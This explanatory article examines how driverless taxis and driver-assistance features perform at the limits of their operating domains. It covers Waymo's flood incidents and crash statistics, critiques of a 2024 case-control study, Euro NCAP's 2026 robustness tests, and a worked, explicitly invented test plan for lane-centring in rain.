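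The narrower domain failed after a month. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour, and another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck. A videographer for the city's newspaper was riding in a different Waymo, which got stuck three times and took two and a half hours to complete a 20-minute commute, according to AJC (2026). Waymo told the paper that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. The company uses these alerts as one input among several, but any rule that relies on them will miss flooding that starts before they are issued.

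The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, on 22 May, in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, because of the forecast. Suspending service early is safer for the fleet, but riders who still have to travel will mostly go with human drivers, who also have trouble in floods. The company has to choose how many needless suspensions to accept for each flood it avoids, which is the same kind of trade-off as in a degradation detector.

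Waymo resumed service in Atlanta the following week. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC (2026) that this was premature and that regulators should require companies to show they can drive safely in bad weather before they deploy. Her firm may profit from suing such companies, but the events support her point. Waymo had tightened its limits in April, but they were still too loose, which became clear only in a real storm.

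In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let its vehicles enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record is very good. These are Waymo's figures for its driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

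| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. For injury crashes, Waymo also adjusts the human figure upward to account for the 32% that are not reported to the police.

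The company then adjusts for where in each city its taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, a fair comparison uses the exposure formula again, applying the taxis' shares of miles to the human rates. This gives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A taxi fleet with 1.2 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 75% below that, compared with 57% below the unadjusted average.

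Researchers independent of Waymo also found a large benefit. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, looked at crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 in almost 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which human drivers would have had roughly two such crashes at their overall rate.

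The gap in San Francisco is more interesting because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, so both figures could be right. A fleet might prevent most injuries and still have many minor collisions.

Empty taxis account for part of the difference in injuries between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in reported crashes had no passengers, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes, this explained about 42% of the difference in how often someone was injured. Waymo replies that an airbag deploys whether or not the car is occupied, and that the reduction in crashes where one deploys is just as large. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

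### Do sudden stops show up in the crash data?

The benefit is smallest in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In most of the rear-end crashes, the other driver probably hit the taxi. Jang found that in severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers did both equally often.

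In Jang's data, driverless vehicles were stationary in 52% of severe rear-end crashes and human-driven vehicles in 65%, which doesn't support blaming these crashes on taxis that stop in unexpected places. Abrupt braking could still be a cause, because a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

Crash data also leave out much of the harm from bad stops. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, to match the police data. The comparison therefore excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped taxi and hits a cyclist, as well as an ambulance's delay when taxis block a junction. The San Francisco jam and the car in the creek would not appear in the table above unless someone was injured or an airbag deployed.

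### How much bad weather the comparison covers

None of the cities in the comparison gets appreciable snow, so the results don't cover driving in it. They must include some driving in rain and fog, but Waymo does not report it separately. Phoenix and Los Angeles, two dry cities, account for 59% of the miles, while Atlanta, by far the rainiest of the five, accounts for 3%.

Waymo (2023) wrote that meaningful comparisons between automated systems should account for weather and hours of operation. It has not managed this for the comparison with human drivers, because the human mileage data are annual averages that show how far people drive in a county, but not how much of that is in rain or after dark. Comparing drivers in the same places removes some of the difference in weather, but not the difference that arises if taxis stay parked during storms while everyone else drives through them. *When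 Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that reporting mileage alongside crash counts is not enough, because a valid comparison also depends on operating conditions and the ODD.

Suspending service in storms is unlikely to explain Waymo's good record. If human drivers do 2% of their miles in storms and crash three times as often there, removing those miles would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 3.63 and shrink Waymo's advantage by less than one percentage point.

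But the overall figure shows very little about how the cars perform in storms, because even a serious weakness there might barely change it. Suppose heavy rain made up 1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars had injury crashes in those miles at twice the average human rate. About 20 of their 182 injury crashes would have happened in heavy rain, and the overall reduction would be 82% instead of 84%.

Publishing the figures by weather would help, but a clear answer would take a long time. If 3% of the Atlanta miles were in heavy rain, that would be about 260,000 miles. Human drivers would have fewer than two injury crashes over that distance at their usual rate for the city. Even if Waymo had none, it could still be no safer than human drivers, because a fleet with the human crash rate would also have none about one time in five.

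For snow, the evidence has to come from tests before the service opens. Waymo says it checks every new version of its software and hardware against set criteria before release. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Chandler is a desert suburb, so these results are weak evidence of how the software would perform on snowy roads where a car needs several times the usual distance to stop.

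### The 2024 study of dawn, dusk and turns

One widely reported study seems to contradict Waymo's results. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, took 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California and matched each with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened at the same or a similar place, at a similar time of day and on the same day of the week. These are three of the results:

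| Condition | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

The study compares crashes only with other crashes and has no mileage data, so it cannot show how often automated vehicles or human drivers crash. An odds ratio above 1 means only that a larger share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in that condition. The method therefore does not support the abstract's claim that automated vehicles crash 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn and dusk.

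Suppose two fleets drive the same distance, with these crashes:

| | Dawn or dusk | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 950 |
| Automated vehicles | 26 | 94 |

In this example, the odds ratio is (26 / 94) / (50 / 950), or about 5.25, as in the study. It is high even though the automated vehicles have 48% fewer crashes than human drivers at dawn and dusk, because they have 90% fewer at other times. For the same reason, an odds ratio of 0.34 for rain does not prove that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

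The estimate for dawn and dusk is also fragile. In the full data, which include Level 2 cars, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The difference reverses only after the researchers match the crashes. If the 3.5% share held among the 548 matched crashes, the estimate would depend on about 19 crashes. Crashes matched on time of day should mostly match on light as well, so the result may depend largely on the season or on how the person filling in the form described the light.

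The crash data include test vehicles that a human was driving at the time, so software did not cause all of the crashes. In 72% of the rear-end crashes where a Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one, the Level 4 vehicle was in manual mode. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas, an engineering lecturer in Madrid, criticised the statistics for not describing in detail which systems the vehicles used or what went wrong in each crash. The study therefore cannot show whether a crash happened because low sun impaired a camera or because a driver behind ran into a taxi that was driving cautiously.

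Newer data on turns are more favourable to driverless taxis. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of the driverless total, between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes were counted. The language model that sorted the crash reports by type was right only 74% of the time overall, but it would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes to account for the difference. Jang warns that the results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier study, which covers every kind of turn and includes vehicles with a human on board. Given the newer results and Waymo's low rate of injuries at intersections, turning is unlikely to still be a particular weakness of driverless taxis.

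It is still unclear how safe driverless taxis are at dawn and dusk compared with human drivers. Waymo's comparison does not adjust for time of day, and Jang's main results do not separate crashes by lighting conditions. The 2024 result is a good reason to study low sun and fading light more closely, which can also impair the cameras in Level 2 cars, but it is not evidence that a driverless taxi ride at sunset is more dangerous than driving yourself.

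## How to test a system at the edge of its domain

Evidence from public roads builds up slowly for rare conditions. Even Waymo's fleet has driven too little in heavy rain to show how safe its cars are in it. On a test track, engineers can create rain or darkness, or stage a difficult encounter with a pedestrian, but they must decide which conditions to create, how severe to make them and how many runs to drive.

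### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the programme that gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, revised its tests for 2026 with this problem in mind, but its basic tests still take place in nominal conditions. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track, no rain and visibility of more than a kilometre. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux without strong shadows, and testers may not drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight, so they could not have run these tests in the low sun of the fatal Arizona crash.

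But each scenario now covers many more situations. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases. It now has 77, combining 11 speeds with seven points of impact across the car's width, according to Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. The manufacturer predicts the result of every combination, and a laboratory checks a few at random. The laboratory drives three to five runs per scenario in the standard range and two in an extended range, which adds higher speeds and smaller overlaps.

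Euro NCAP then adds "robustness layers", which are variations on the basic test:

| Layer | What changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person steers and controls the speed instead of robots | Track test |
| Target's motion | Speed, braking, starting position or heading | Track test |
| Darkness | Daytime scenarios take place at 1 lux | Field data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stationary car in the next lane shines its headlights | Field data; track test on request |
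| Clutter and obstruction | Poles, bins, parked cars or bystanders | Mostly field data; some track tests on request |
| Target's type and appearance | For example, a lorry instead of a car, or different clothing | Field data |
| Weather and dirt | Rain, fog, ice, moisture or dirt | Field data |
| Low sun | Glare in daytime scenarios | Field data |

From the layers in the first two rows, the laboratory picks one at random for each scenario and applies it to all the standard-range runs. For instance, a pedestrian may walk 3 km/h faster than usual, or a stationary car may stand at an angle of 20 degrees. If the car does worse than predicted, it loses credit for that layer. If it fails the same layer in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, it loses that credit in every scenario with that kind of road user.

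The requirement in darkness is looser. When Euro NCAP requests a track test, the car passes unless its result falls into the lowest band. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h, that band starts at an impact speed of 30 km/h, so a car that hits the target at 29 km/h would still pass. Several pedestrian scenarios also have night versions in the standard range, where a car loses more points for hitting the pedestrian at speed.

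The layers contribute little to the score. About 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from the standard range, 10% from the extended range and 10% from all the layers together. Between six and ten layers apply to each scenario, so the weather layer is worth 1% to 1.7% of the scenario's points. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still earn a good rating, and they expect the weighting to rise in future.

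### What counts as field data

Field data can cover more kinds of rain and fog than any test track, and manufacturers already collect a lot of it. Its value depends on how they select and report it.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has spaces for the distance driven, the share of driving at night and on wet or snowy roads, and detection and false-alarm rates. Manufacturers may leave spaces blank, especially for figures they consider commercially sensitive. The form has no space for how heavy the rain or how thick the fog was. Euro NCAP aims to judge whether the manufacturer made "reasonable and appropriate efforts" to validate the system, not to compare detection rates. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

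The manufacturer must also submit at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, for every layer and type of road user it claims. The clips show that the system can detect a pedestrian in rain, but not how often it does. A system that detected only one pedestrian in ten would produce three good clips after about 30 encounters. Euro NCAP could make the test stricter by choosing clips at random from a complete log of encounters, so that the sample could include missed pedestrians too.

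Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is "not fully independent" where it relies on manufacturers' evidence, and they call this arrangement transitional. Track tests in rain would be more independent, but they are expensive and hard to repeat exactly in different laboratories.

### A camera and a radar under the new tests

Applus+ IDIADA, a Spanish vehicle-testing company, and Euro NCAP measured how much the new layers affect the sensors themselves. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues fitted one production-grade camera and one long-range radar to a saloon car and drove it at dummy cars on a track. Satellite receivers gave the target's true position to within about 2 cm. The team compared detection rates and errors in position and speed with and without each layer.

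The results matched the physics of the two sensors. Darkness affected the camera most, making it detect the target much less often and make larger errors in distance and speed. Turning the target car at an angle also reduced the camera's detection beyond 100 metres and increased its distance errors at closer range. The radar lost little performance under any layer, though it misjudged the sideways position of an angled car.

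Perez and colleagues concluded that manufacturers could meet most of the new demands by tuning the control software, which determines when and how hard the car brakes. Tuning is largely a one-off development cost, whereas a better sensor adds to the cost of every car.

Tuning can help if the sensors detect the target early enough. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h might need 12 metres to stop once it brakes. If it detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead but waits a second to confirm the detection, it hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h. Halving the wait lets it stop in time, at the risk of more false alarms. But if the camera first detects the pedestrian at 10 metres, the car will hit them at 20 km/h even if it brakes at once, and no change to the control software can make up for the late detection.

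Early tests of four complete cars support the conclusion for changes in the target's motion. Palao and colleagues report that these changes reduced braking performance more often than changes to the scene did. Target motion only modestly affected the sensors in the IDIADA study, so much of the problem probably lies in the software that uses the sensor data. But some cars did much worse when the testers added traffic cones or a parked car, so perception was the weak point for those models.

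The conclusion is much less secure for the new demands as a whole. The study measured two sensors and did not change any control software. It used only car targets, which return strong radar echoes, so it does not show that radar could compensate for a camera that misses a pedestrian at night. When another car crossed the road ahead, usually neither sensor detected it early enough for the team to judge the layers. Detecting crossing cars earlier requires a wider field of view or additional sensors.

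The study did not cover weather, sun glare, or the target's type or appearance, which are four of the eight layers that apply to the stationary-car scenario. Based on earlier research, Perez and colleagues expect weather and appearance to have a significant effect. Tuning may be enough for a target that moves unexpectedly on a clear day, but the study provides no evidence that it is enough in rain.

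### Describing a rain limit

A manufacturer has to test its system in rain to know how well it works in rain. The rest of this section works through a test plan for a lane-centring feature, which steers on motorways while adaptive cruise control sets the speed. Both the feature and the results are invented.

The plan begins with a description of the operational design domain (ODD). It follows the international standard *Road Vehicles*, known as ISO 34503, whose format also works for a Level 2 feature:

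- **Scenery:** motorways with clear lane markings, bends with a radius of at least 500 metres, and no roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions:** daylight, no fog, and rain of up to 10 mm an hour, averaged over one minute.
- **Dynamic elements:** motor traffic only, with a top speed of 110 km/h in dry weather and 90 km/h in rain.

Each entry in the ODD needs a measurable limit. Under ISO 34503, including a broad category includes everything within it, so an ODD that simply lists "rain" covers a cloudburst. The averaging time also matters. If rain falls at 60 mm an hour for ten seconds and no other rain falls that minute, the one-minute average is 10 mm an hour. The burst would meet a limit of 10 mm an hour averaged over a minute, even though it could blind the camera, so engineers need to test short bursts or add a separate limit for them.

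ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", meaning the real conditions where people will use the vehicle. If the ODD excludes rain above 10 mm an hour and the intended roads get 20 hours of such rain a year, the feature will have to hand over to the driver during those hours. A manufacturer can estimate those hours from local weather records before it sells any cars.

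### Finding the triggering conditions

The next step is to find out what could make the feature fail. Another international standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera cannot tell a lane line from its reflection. It calls the circumstances that set off such a hazard "triggering conditions". The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing should reduce the risk from known hazards and uncover unknown ones.

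Engineers can look for triggering conditions by following the information from the road to the steering:

| Stage | What could go wrong in rain | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Water hides the paint or reflects a bright sky | Water depth, angle of the light |
| Air | Lorries throw up spray | Traffic, speed, water depth |
| Windscreen | Drops distort the image between wiper strokes | Rainfall, wiper speed |
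| Software | A shiny tar seam resembles a lane line | Road repairs, angle of the light |
| Tyres | Less grip makes the car run wide | Water depth, speed, tyre wear |

Only one of these depends directly on how hard it is raining at that moment. After a storm, rainfall may be zero while water still covers the lane markings and lorries still throw up spray. These conditions are inside the declared ODD, so the plan has to include wet roads with no rain. The manufacturer might also need to add a limit for water depth or lane-marking visibility.

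Crash reports, complaints and recordings from test cars can reveal conditions that the engineers did not think of. The engineers can also discover such conditions by taking a few long drives in real rain before deciding what the track tests should contain.

### Measuring severity

"Heavy rain" can mean different things at different tracks, so testers need physical units. They record rainfall in millimetres per hour, water depth in millimetres, and the contrast between lane markings and the road. They also record drop sizes, because a fine mist from a rig may affect a camera differently from natural rain falling at the same rate.

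The rig covers 400 metres of track, including a 500-metre-radius bend. Watering a strip eight metres wide at 10 mm an hour takes 32,000 litres an hour. Unlike AAA's spray on the windscreen, the rig also wets the road and fills the air with drops. The strip needs several rain gauges along its length, because an average of 10 mm an hour could mean 5 mm at one end and 15 mm at the other.

The plan then sets a different requirement for each part of the ODD:

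| Part of the test | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the limit | Wet road without rain, then 5 mm an hour | Stay in lane without needless alerts |
| At the limit | 10 mm an hour | Stay in lane |
| Beyond the limit | 15, 20 and 30 mm an hour | Measure how quickly performance falls |
| Across the limit | From a dry road into 20 mm an hour | Detect the exit, warn the driver and hand over safely |
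| Switching on outside | 20 mm an hour | Refuse to engage |

ISO 34503 calls for tests inside, across and outside the domain's boundary, including attempts to engage the feature where it should not work. Testers disable the rain check for runs beyond the limit so that they can measure the steering. A safety driver sits behind the wheel throughout, and a run fails if a tyre touches a lane line before the driver intervenes.

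### How many runs are enough

If the feature fails on a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
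| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten clean runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails a quarter of the time would still produce them about once in 18 attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 clean runs, and ruling out 1% takes 299. If one run fails, ruling out 5% takes 93 runs, because testers need more clean runs to show that the failure was unusual.

Even 1% is a high failure rate for driving. Each run covers 400 metres, so 1% means one lane departure every 40 km. The testers would need almost 7,500 clean runs to show, at the same confidence, that the feature leaves its lane less than once per 1,000 km in this rain. Track tests are therefore better for finding serious weaknesses than for proving that failures are rare.

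The formula also shows how much a Euro NCAP rating can establish. A manufacturer that claims performance in every scenario faces up to 79 standard-range runs on the track. If all of them match its predictions, at most about 4% of its predictions across all scenarios are likely to be wrong. But only 12 of those runs involve pedestrians at night, so even if all 12 match, the error rate in those scenarios could still be as high as 22%.

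The percentages apply only if the testers fix the number of runs in advance. They no longer apply if the testers stop as soon as they have a clean series, or repeat failed runs until one succeeds. Under Euro NCAP's rules, if a car fails a test that has no robustness layer, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. This protects manufacturers from bad luck but makes unreliable systems harder to detect. A car that fails such a test one time in five would pass it 93% of the time instead of 80%.

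Ten runs in the same ten minutes are not independent. They share the same light, water depth and wiper blades, so they may all succeed or fail together. Spreading the ten runs over several days and cars gives more information.

### Searching for the failure boundary

Testers cannot drive 299 runs in every combination of rain, speed and bend, so they first search for the conditions where the feature starts to fail.

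The simplest way to find the rainfall at which a system fails is to keep halving the range that could contain it. For example, testers might start with a range of 0 to 80 mm an hour. The car leaves its lane at 40 but not at 20, so they try 30. It fails there, passes at 25 and fails at 27.5. These five runs place the limit between 25 and 27.5 mm an hour, whereas testing the whole range in steps of 2.5 would have taken 32 runs.

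Halving works well only if the car always behaves the same way at the same rainfall. If it fails on one run in seven at 20 mm an hour, a failure on the first run there would send the search below 20, and it would never return to the right place. Another method raises the rainfall after three clean runs in a row and lowers it after every failure. The search then hovers around the rainfall at which the car has a 50% chance of three clean runs in a row, or a failure rate of about 21% per run. This method can recover from an unlucky failure, but finding the rainfall at which the car fails only 1% of the time would take far longer.

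Real conditions involve several variables at once. Five speeds, five bends and four levels of marking contrast make 100 combinations. Finding the rainfall limit for each by repeatedly halving the range would take 500 runs, compared with 3,200 for testing every step. Adaptive methods need even fewer runs because they share information between combinations. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested combination and how uncertain that prediction is. After each run, the computer updates the model and selects the combination for which the pass-or-fail prediction is least certain as the suggested next test. A result at 90 km/h improves the prediction for 95 km/h, so the testers need not repeat the whole search there.

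The method saves the most test runs when performance changes smoothly with conditions, but it can miss isolated failures. For example, the feature might cope with steady rain but fail in drizzle, when the wipers sweep only every few seconds. Testers who assumed that more rain was always worse would not test drizzle once the feature had passed in steady rain. They should therefore use perhaps a fifth of their runs to test random combinations of conditions, including easy ones.

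### Plotting performance against rainfall

Once they know roughly where the boundary is, the testers drive a fixed number of runs at each level. They spend the most at the declared limit, because that is the condition the manufacturer has promised to handle. They also measure the smallest gap between the tyres and the lane line in each run:

| Rainfall (mm an hour) | Runs | Lane departures | Highest failure rate still allowed | Median smallest gap |
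|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, wet road | 20 | 0 | 14% | 45 cm |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 14% | 41 cm |
| 10 (limit) | 59 | 0 | 5% | 34 cm |
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 22% | 25 cm |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 40% | 15 cm |
| 30 | 20 | 13 | 82% | 8 cm over the line |

The gap gives an early warning that a pass or fail result would miss. Between a wet road and the limit, the car has no departures but loses a quarter of its margin.

A smooth curve through the failures makes use of all 159 runs. A common choice is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. For these results it is approximately

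p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.26(s − 27)))

where s is the rainfall in millimetres an hour. On this curve, the car fails on about 1% of runs at the limit, 5% at 16 mm an hour and half at 27. The estimate for the limit is lower than the 5% that 59 clean runs could rule out on their own, because it also uses the failures in heavier rain.

That estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, however. Engineers could instead start from the gaps at the limit. If these follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 cm, the chance of reaching the line is about one in 90,000. The two methods use the same tests, but their estimates differ by a factor of roughly a thousand. The second is likely to be too optimistic if something other than ordinary drift takes the car out of its lane, such as the camera suddenly following a tar seam. Neither method should replace direct testing near the limit.

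The curve also helps the manufacturer decide where to set the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 mm of rain an hour. If the car can estimate 10 when the true figure is 15, the feature must work acceptably at 15. If the curve rises gently beyond the limit, the feature can tolerate such errors. If failures jumped from 1% at 10 mm an hour to 60% at 12, the manufacturer would need a lower limit or a much better rain sensor. When choosing where to add runs, testers should also consider how common each condition is and how much harm a failure there would do.

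### Timing the warning and the handover

In the runs across the limit, the car drives at 90 km/h from a dry road into rain of 20 mm an hour. The testers record when it enters the rain, when the software recognises it, when the alert starts and when the feature stops steering, much as NHTSA has asked Tesla to do for fog and glare. Track drivers know what is coming, so their own reactions are no guide. The plan uses takeover times from earlier experiments instead, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a slower case of 6 seconds:

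| Stage | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| From entering the rain to recognising it | 2.0 s | 6.0 s |
| From recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| From alert to the driver's response | 2.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Total | 5.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Distance at 90 km/h | 130 m | 313 m |

The feature has to keep the car in its lane throughout this time, in rain it was not designed for. It must therefore work somewhat beyond its declared limit, which is another reason to test there.

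If the feature stops steering three seconds after the alert, an average driver will have just taken over, but a slow one will need another three seconds, during which nobody steers. If the car went straight in that time instead of following the bend's 500-metre radius, it would drift 5.6 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane. It would be much safer for the feature to slow the car and keep steering until the driver responds.

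The driver response assumed in a test can determine the result. In its tests of collision warnings, Euro NCAP uses a robot that brakes 1.2 seconds after the warning. That delay may suit a driver who is already steering and controlling the speed, but it is too short to represent someone who has been supervising a reliable system for half an hour.

Testers also need to count false alerts, which they can do on long drives in light rain, where the feature should keep working. Without this count, a manufacturer could get excellent warning times from a system that alerts the driver in even the lightest rain. Euro NCAP has a similar safeguard for emergency braking. If a system cuts the car's speed by more than 35 km/h, the manufacturer must show that it rarely brakes without cause.

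### Saving runs with simulation

A computer can simulate thousands of runs overnight, but most would be uneventful if conditions appeared as often as they do on the road. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often, then adjusts the results to account for how often those conditions occur on the road.

For example, heavy rain on worn lane markings might occur on one trip in 1,000, with the feature failing on 10% of those trips and never on the others. The true failure rate is one in 10,000 trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 trips to produce ten failures. If engineers put the dangerous combination into half of the simulated trips, 200 trips produce ten failures. The combination is then 500 times as common as in reality, so engineers count each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 10 / 500 / 200, or one in 10,000. This matches the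 true rate and requires 1/500 as many trips as ordinary simulation.

Newer methods train a second program to find the conditions most likely to make the car fail, so engineers don't need to know them beforehand. Both older and newer methods can still underestimate the risk if the car also fails in conditions that the simulations rarely include. Every result depends on how closely the simulated rain, camera and car match the real ones.

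To check this, the engineers should predict the track results before the testers drive the runs. Comparing only passes and failures would waste information, so they compare the smallest gap to the lane line:

| Rainfall (mm an hour) | Gap on the track | Gap in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, wet road | 45 cm | 44 cm |
| 10 | 34 cm | 37 cm |
| 20 | 15 cm | 30 cm |

This simulator is accurate without rain, slightly overestimates performance at the limit, and is badly wrong at 20 mm an hour. It would place the failure boundary at a much higher rainfall than the true one. Engineers could use it to compare steering software on a wet road, but not to decide how much rain the feature can handle. Subtracting the known error would help at the rainfall levels they have checked, but the error grows too quickly to extend the correction safely to 30 mm an hour.

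Euro NCAP has a similar check for manufacturers that base their predictions on simulation. They must simulate every case in the range they claim, so they cannot leave out difficult ones. The laboratory then drives randomly chosen cases and allows the measured impact speed to differ from the prediction by 2 km/h. If three of five runs match, a manufacturer with a validated simulation still earns 60% of the predicted score, while one without supporting evidence earns nothing. This rewards manufacturers for building good simulators. But Euro NCAP does not accept simulation as evidence for the weather, glare and appearance layers, and relies on field data instead.

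### When a published test becomes a target

A manufacturer that knows the exact test can tune its system to pass without making it equally good elsewhere. Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's driver-assistance tests, said in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that some manufacturers had done this. Under the old tests, he said, there was "a formula to get five stars and everyone knows how to do it". Moving the car slightly to one side, or adding another car beside the target, could change the result dramatically.

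Random selection from 77 combinations makes rehearsing for the test harder than it was with four, but the new variations are public too. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes nine clutter layouts for an adult pedestrian crossing from the near side, and a manufacturer could rehearse all of them. One has a street-light pole 23 cm thick, 2.5 metres from the centreline of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path. Others have parked bicycles, bollards or a bin.

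Preparation for a test can also make cars better. Night braking for pedestrians improved greatly after testers began to measure it, and a car that becomes able to detect a pedestrian behind any ordinary pole is safer on the road. Preparation is a problem when the improvement is confined to the test layout. Testers can check for this by comparing the published layout with close variants, such as a 15 cm pole or a pedestrian who starts half a metre further back. A car might have no failures in 59 runs of the published version but nine in 59 runs of the variants. If both were equally difficult, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 700 times.

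Manufacturers can fairly object to secret tests, because they need to know what is expected of them and two laboratories should give the same car the same result. Testers can meet most of this objection by publishing the range of conditions and the pass mark, then drawing the exact values at random for each round. Every car in a round should face the same values, which the testers can publish afterwards so that manufacturers can check the results. For the lane-centring feature, the manufacturer would know that rainfall could be anywhere up to 10 mm an hour, but not which rainfall levels, bends or markings the testers would use.

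Buyers also need more detail than an overall rating. The first two cars rated under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars in July 2026, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs, reported that they scored 83% and 89% for crash avoidance. Weather counts for so few points that a car could reach either score even if its maker claimed no ability in rain or fog. Publishing the result for each layer would let buyers check the conditions they drive in.
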